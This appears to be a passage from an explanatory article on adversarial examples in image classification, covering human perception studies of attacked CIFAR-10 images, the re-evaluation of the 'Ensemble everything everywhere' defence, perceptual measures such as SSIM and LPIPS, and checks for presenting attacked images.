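If an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.08, shifting all the weak features against the label moves their average from 0.04 to −0.04, and the classifier is almost always wrong. The strong feature is either 1 or −1, so the same shift cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore keeps its 95% accuracy, and an attacker would need a shift of more than 1 to change its prediction.

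In a photograph, the strong feature might correspond to the shape of a cat's head and the weak ones to faint patterns across thousands of pixels. An attack on an ordinary network can use the faint patterns. An adversarially trained network relies on them less, so the attacker has to alter features that people also use to recognise the animal.

Real networks show signs of this. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss for each pixel and found that the gradients of robust models were much closer to what people see as important in the image. They also report that the features of robust models allow clean transitions between classes, like those image generators make.

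Bartoldson and colleagues saw features of the target class in attacked CIFAR-10 images at the usual budget of 8/255. Some of the images that fooled their best model contained attributes of birds, deer or dogs that were clearly absent from the originals. One horse looked like a dog after the attack. Even the weaker attack used in training, with ten steps of PGD, made the same horse look like something between the two animals.

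An evaluator can separate the two explanations by varying the attack and the model one at a time. If a stronger attack on the same model reaches the target label with a smaller, shapeless perturbation, the target features came from the weaker attack. If the features remain under every attack tried but never appear on an undefended network, they probably come from the model.

### Do people still see the original class?

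If an attacked cat looks like a dog to people, the label "cat" may no longer be right. Testing this requires viewers who don't know the answer. Papernot and colleagues asked 349 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, whether an image was a digit and, if so, which one. Viewers correctly named 95.3% of unaltered MNIST digits, 90% of attacked digits with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of attacked digits with more pixels changed.

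Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked whether a small norm guarantees that people will still see the same object. They assigned each of 399 participants to a single norm and one of three groups. The first group saw unaltered images, the second saw attacked images meant to look like the originals, and the third saw images at a similar distance from the originals that were meant to mislead both people and the network.

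Each participant labelled 25 images, choosing from ten classes, and saw every image at its original size and enlarged two and four times. The networks were robust models by Mądry and colleagues. For CIFAR-10, the researchers used gradient attacks to make both kinds of altered image. They steered one set towards high structural similarity to the original and the other towards low similarity, measured by SSIM (explained below).

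| Norm and dataset | Size of change | Unaltered | Meant to look the same | Meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4 to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The last three columns show the share of answers that matched the true label. In each row, the two kinds of altered image have about the same norm, but people's accuracy differs by 32 to 94 points. The norm alone is therefore a poor guide to whether people will still recognise the object.

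The L0 result contrasts sharply with that of Papernot and colleagues, whose attack could change 112 pixels while most people still read the digit correctly. A member of Sharif's team changed about 35 pixels by hand in a photo editor, and almost nobody read the digit correctly. The team member knew which strokes to add or remove, whereas Papernot's attack chose pixels using the network's gradients.

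The CIFAR-10 results come from larger perturbations than the usual budgets allow, so they don't show that people misread images within those budgets. An L2 distance of 6 is 12 times the leaderboard budget of 0.5, and an L-infinity distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds.

### People's labels at the usual budget

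Bartoldson and colleagues tested the usual L-infinity budget. They collected all 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack, including about 632 that it misclassified even without an attack. Three of the researchers labelled each attacked image, rated their confidence as low or high, and then labelled the clean version. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

On average, the three people were 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean ones, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. GPT-4 got 44% of the attacked images right. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

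For 39% of the invalid images, or roughly 280, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive because they appear to show an object of the wrong class. The other invalid images were ambiguous and showed no clear object.

The estimate that people would fail on roughly 10% of attacked test images comes from a slightly different calculation. It assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the model got right, and adds their average score on the other 2,629, for an overall accuracy of 90.46%. This may be too high, since people would probably mislabel a few of the 7,371 as well.

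However, not all of the remaining 9.54% is due to the attack. Going by the figures, the three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly and also mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions. The 727 invalid images (7.3% of the test set) are a more direct estimate of how often the label stopped fitting, but they include some images that were unclear from the start. Excluding all 727 raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

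All three people knew the dataset and belonged to the team whose model was being tested, so a study with outside viewers could give a different figure. The results also apply only to attacks on one very robust model. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments on larger images in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. Attacks on ordinary networks fooled people only when they had little time to look at the images.

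### Can people spot an altered image?

A person may recognise the cat in an attacked image and still notice that something is wrong with the image. Several recent studies measure whether people notice this, but they use different attacks from those in the CIFAR-10 tests.

*SCOOTER* (2025) collected more than 30,000 ratings from online participants on unrestricted attacks, which have no limit on the norm but are supposed to keep the image looking natural. People could easily tell the attacked images from authentic ones, although earlier papers had described such attacks as imperceptible. Early signs also suggested that a high success rate against networks did not mean an attack was hard to notice.

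*IAP* (2025) compared two attacks that change only a small patch of the image. Its 28 participants, all with a background in machine learning, saw 20 pairs of images. For each pair, they could mark the left image, the right image, both or neither as adversarial. They picked out the attacked image in 94.5% of pairs for one attack and 4.2% for the other.

The 4.2% detection rate is well below the 25% that random guessing among four answers would give. This is possible because participants could answer that both images looked clean. If they had to pick one of the two, they would be right about 50% of the time even when the attack was completely invisible, so detection rates from the two designs are not comparable.

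A third design shows single images and varies the budget. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), each participant judges 50 photographs of birds, ten of them unaltered and ten at each of four budgets, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The same design would work for CIFAR-10 and show the budget at which people begin to notice the changes. The analysis has to report false alarms, because someone who calls every image altered would be right 80% of the time.

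*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reviews comparisons of people and models on attacked and corrupted images, and notes that these generally show systematic differences whether or not viewing time is limited. Because of these differences, a model's label can't replace asking people what they see.

### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence

In 2024, researchers used the appearance of attacked images as an argument for a new defence. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically produce changes that people can interpret. They called this the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis and built a classifier to support it, which works like this:

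1. Make copies of the image at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, and add random noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and colour.
2. Enlarge the copies to full size, stack them and feed the stack to one network.
3. Compute class scores from several of the network's layers, not just the last one.
4. Combine the scores with a rule called CrossMax.

CrossMax is meant to prevent one overconfident layer from determining the label. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest remaining score across the layers from all of that class's scores. Finally, it takes a middle value for each class, such as the median or the third highest, instead of the average.

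Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255 without adversarial training, and about 78% with it. The adversarial images also looked promising, because attacks on the model produced recognisable images of the target class even without a source image.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, then trained the defence with its published code and attacked it again at the same budget. Their model had a robust accuracy of 61.8% under AutoAttack, lower than the 72% in the original paper, which used larger models and longer training. The table shows how the figure fell as they adapted a PGD attack to the defence:

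| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| the same, computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| with gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| with further tuning and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| best of this attack and an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

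The results come from only 100 test images per dataset, so the 10.9% figure has a 95% range of about 6% to 19%, all of it far below 61.8%.

The defence had masked its gradients, meaning they didn't point towards the nearest successful perturbations. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image, they found sharp spikes where a gradient attack could get stuck. Most spikes came from the random changes to the input, and averaging over many runs smoothed them. Replacing CrossMax with a plain average produced better gradients, and the perturbations the attack found with them also worked on the full defence.

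A test of the original evaluation would have revealed the problem. Zhang and colleagues replaced the network's last layer with one designed so that every image had a successful perturbation nearby, but the attack from the original evaluation found one only 60% of the time.

### Why the pictures were misleading

The recognisable images came from attacks with no limit on perturbation size, which can make large changes over many steps. Such an attack can follow the broad shape of the loss even if the loss is too jagged for a search within 8/255 to succeed. The images were therefore evidence about large changes, not the small ones covered by the robustness claim.

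The way a perturbation is built can also make it recognisable. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that an attack expressed as a sum of patterns at several resolutions looks interpretable by default. They used this method to turn pretrained classifiers, and models that match images with text, into image generators. If models without the new defence also produce such pictures, the pictures cannot be strong evidence that the defence works.

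Zhang and colleagues also printed magnified perturbations from their own successful attacks. Some were clearly interpretable, including one that changed a cat into a dog, but others were not. A paper that showed only the interpretable ones would have seemed to support the defence, even though the attack had broken it in every case. Many robust models have interpretable gradients, but so did ME-Net, an earlier defence that turned out to have little robustness.

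The original version of the re-evaluation ran several attacks in sequence and measured each attack's budget from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image. The perturbations could therefore grow to 80/255, ten times the allowed size. Fort (2025) pointed out the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* and reported a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 with the correct limit. The figures in the table come from the corrected version of the re-evaluation.

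Fort also questioned whether all the successful attacks were really errors. At a lecture, the audience saw two attacked images, chose from a limited set of classes, and agreed with the model's wrong label. Bartoldson and colleagues' deceptive images show that this can happen, but the lecture's two images are far too few to estimate how often, and a short list of classes can push viewers towards the target. Invalid images made up 7.3% of the test set for Bartoldson and colleagues' model. They would have to be many times more common here to explain a robust accuracy of 10.9%.

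### What SSIM and LPIPS measure

Since norms describe appearance poorly, some researchers report a measure of perceptual similarity as well. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares two images in small windows and averages the results. For a window x in the original and the same window x′ in the attacked image, the usual formula is

SSIM = [ (2μμ′ + c₁) / (μ² + μ′² + c₁) ] · [ (2s + c₂) / (σ² + σ′² + c₂) ]

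Here μ and μ′ are the average brightness of the two windows, σ² and σ′² are their variances, and s is their covariance, which is high when the same pixels are bright in both. The constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. Identical images score 1.

SSIM can distinguish changes that the norms treat as equal. In each of these calculated examples, every value in a window with average brightness 0.5 moves by exactly 8/255, so the L2 and L-infinity norms are the same:

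| Change | SSIM |
|---|---|
| every value rises | 0.998 |
| random rises and falls over strongly textured fur (standard deviation 0.2) | 0.99 |
| random rises and falls over an almost plain sky (standard deviation 0.01) | 0.53 |

The order makes sense because noise is easier to see in a plain sky than in fur. It is also consistent with Sharif and colleagues' experiment, in which people recognised far more high-SSIM images than low-SSIM images at the same norm.

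But SSIM compares the same positions in both images, so small movements lower the score. In an example from Sharif and colleagues, a slightly rotated image of a horse scores only 0.36 against the original. They also found that, by SSIM, photographs of two different animals were more similar (0.89) than one of those photographs and a noisy copy of itself (0.77).

LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, compares what a neural network computes from the two images. It is a distance, so identical images score 0. The calculation has four steps:

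1. Run both images through a network trained to classify photographs.
2. At several layers, rescale the features at each position to a standard length.
3. Square the differences between the two images' features and multiply them by learned weights.
4. Average over the positions and add up the layers.

The weights in LPIPS come from experiments in which people saw an original patch and two distorted versions and chose the version that looked closer. LPIPS can therefore account for textures and shapes that a pixel-by-pixel comparison misses. However, it depends on a neural network, and adversarial perturbations are designed to change what such networks compute, so a change that people cannot see might produce a large distance. CIFAR-10 images are also very small for LPIPS. In VGG, a network often used for LPIPS, the last convolutional layers reduce a 32 by 32 image to a grid of only 2 by 2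 positions, so enlarging the image first can change the score.

Studies disagree on how well such measures match human judgement. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that pixel norms, SSIM and distances between a network's features all failed to match people's perception of small changes. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) collected ratings of attacked images and also rejected the norms, but considered image-quality measures a solid alternative. The measures may work better for clearly visible distortion than for changes near the limit of visibility.

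People seem to agree on which altered images look most like the original. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 participants looked at CIFAR-10 images and traffic signs, each with up to 20 altered versions, and picked the five versions closest to the original. Their choices were consistent but differed from a ranking by the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. A human test can therefore produce consistent results even though no formula reliably predicts them.

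### Checks to accompany a picture

Several inexpensive checks make a picture of an attacked image much more useful:

- **The saved file.** Save the attacked image and use a separate program to reload it, measure its distance from the original and run the original model on it. Zhang and colleagues adopted this practice after their error, which such a check would have caught.
- **The selection.** State how many attacked images there were, how many attacks succeeded and what rule picked the ones in the figure.
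- **The display.** Give the enlargement method and use the same gain for every difference image.
- **A noise control.** Print a copy of the original with random noise of the same norm. If it looks just like the attacked image but keeps the right label, the attack's success comes from the pattern of the perturbation and not from its size.
- **A comparison of models and attacks.** Before crediting a model with visible target features, attack the same images on an undefended network, and try a stronger attack on the original model.
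- **Independent viewers.** For any claim about what people see, show the original and attacked versions to separate groups, offer all ten classes, and don't reveal the source or target.
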